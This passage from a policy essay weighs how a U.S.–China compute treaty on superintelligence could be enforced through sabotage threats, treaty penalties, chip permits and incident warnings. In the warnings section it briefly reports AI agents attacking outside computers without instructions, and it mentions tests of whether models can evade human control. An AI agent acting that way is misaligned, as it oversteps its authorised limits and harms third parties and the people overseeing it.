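A training run might recover even faster. Developers can restart from the latest saved copy of a model, which is how Meta's Llama 3 run continued after hundreds of faults. A saboteur who crashed the system would set the developer back a few hours. To do lasting damage, they would have to ruin the chips, cut off the power for months or corrupt the model without anyone noticing, all of which are harder.

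In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object to the nuclear comparison. The threat of sabotage does work quite differently from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, and each side can hide enough missiles to retaliate even after being hit. Sabotage has to come before the dangerous model exists, based on intelligence that may be wrong, and the target may be able to hide what the saboteur wants to destroy.

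Jason Ross Arnold makes the problem of intelligence the centre of *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published by AI Frontiers. A government could miss a real project or attack an imaginary one. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any year that a rival is running a secret project to build superintelligence. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would detect it 90% of the time, and that in a year with no such project they have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. When they do raise the alarm, there is only a 15% chance that the project exists. (The numbers are invented, but secret projects are presumably rare, and that alone makes false alarms a large share of the total.)

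Attacks would also tend to hit the wrong sites. A 100 MW data centre is easy to find and bomb, but under a treaty it would probably already have inspectors. Cheating is more likely at a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which an attacker would have to find first.

The United States or China could conceivably bomb the other's data centres. Nuclear-armed states have struck each other's territory before, as India and Pakistan did for four days in May 2025. Both of those governments wanted to stop quickly, but a government that thought its whole future depended on the data centre might not. Strikes would also very likely end the treaty's inspections, as they did in Iran.

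Threats of sabotage may still deter a country from openly racing to build superintelligence in a few giant data centres. They are least convincing against hidden projects, and they carry a risk of war that depends on how well each side can see what the other is doing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal therefore needs much of the same monitoring as a treaty.

### Penalties in the draft treaty

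Scher and colleagues combine several of these responses. Their draft goes beyond sanctions and allows members to take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying hardware. Members could use them against outsiders as well as one another, but only as a last resort.

Legal permission to attack would help most against a small country. It would let other governments act without seeming like aggressors, and they could agree beforehand on what justified an attack. It would change much less between the United States and China. The country attacked would deny that the evidence was credible, and the Executive Council could not settle the dispute because that country would be on it. Legal permission also would not make it any safer to bomb a nuclear power.

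The draft's best protection against a great power is the inspectors on site, whom a government would have to expel or deceive before it could misuse its registered chips. Its rival would learn of an expulsion within hours and could start to respond in kind the same day. That might be fast enough if a breakout needed months of training, but not if algorithms improved so much that a few days were enough.

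A treaty could also try to enforce its limits without requiring anyone to decide on a punishment. If chips needed a new permit from both governments every month, they would stop working when either government refused. This penalty would be quick, and it would be credible because a government could impose it by doing nothing. But it would also let each government disrupt the other's economy, which neither is likely to accept unless chips without a permit could still serve customers and lost only the ability to train AI models. The plan also requires locks that a state's engineers can't remove from chips they possess. Nobody has built such a lock, and a state would probably remove the locks from its hidden chips first.

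### States outside the treaty

The treaty would be easier to enforce against smaller countries, as long as the United States and China agree. Few other states have enough advanced chips to train a frontier model, none can make the chips entirely by itself, and the draft would stop outsiders from buying more. The two governments could also pass sanctions through the Security Council if the other permanent members didn't object. Under the NPT, two superpowers similarly tried to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

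Outsiders would have less reason to resist if joining brought them benefits. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear medicine and power, and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry. A compute treaty could offer members access to approved models and a share of the computing time in registered data centres. This would be a smaller commitment than the American promise to defend allies that gave up the bomb, but it is worth less to a country that fears its neighbour. France, for example, might also object to a rule that kept its companies behind American ones, and it has a veto in the UN Security Council.

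The arrangement would weaken if either great power started protecting its friends. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN investigation that had blamed its ally Syria for a sarin attack. China or the United States could shield a friendly country's data centre in the same way. A great power might even prefer to cheat by letting an ally host hidden chips and denying any knowledge of them.

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which has no seat at the UN. A treaty that required counting chips as they leave the factory would need Taiwan's cooperation, but China would be unlikely to let Taiwan sign as a state. Negotiators could probably find another way for Taiwan to take part, since it already attends the Asia-Pacific summits as "Chinese Taipei" and the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants. Either side could still hold up the talks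 over the issue.

### Starting with warnings

This autumn's agreements are modest compared with a compute treaty, but warnings avoid most of the problem of punishment. A government that reports an accident gives up little and may prevent a mistaken attack. In the summer, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers without instructions. If a Chinese power company had been among the targets, officials in Beijing might have struggled to tell a runaway experiment from an American operation. Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of misreading in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes. He points out that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to report an incident and no common understanding of how to respond.

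The Cold War followed a similar order. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. In 1971, a year before SALT I, they agreed to report accidents that might look like a nuclear attack. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. Each agreement gave officials practice in exchanging information that the other side could check, though none limited a weapon and the hotline may not have caused any of the treaties that did.

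Several proposals would build on the September channel. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* would adapt existing military contacts, include technical officials and companies, and have both sides review each incident afterwards. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for the two sides to define which safety concerns are urgent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes sharing ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. Such tests are useful to both sides and reveal fairly little about a company's best models, although a good test for dangerous abilities could also help someone trying to build a model that has them.

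A communication channel is useless if one side does not answer. China suspended several military talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, on the day the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Governments also dislike reporting their own failures. The Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl accident for two days, until Swedish monitors detected the fallout. Five months later, it joined other countries in signing a convention that requires prompt notice of such accidents.

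Advance notice of very large training runs would be the equivalent of a missile-test notice. At a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, each government would have only a small number of huge sites to report, and the other could check most of the reports by satellite without sending inspectors. Companies would dislike having to disclose their schedules, but they would not have to disclose their code, and the rule would not restrict what they trained. An unreported 100 MW site would be suspicious in itself, and officials would have an agreed place to ask about it before anyone considered an embargo or an attack.
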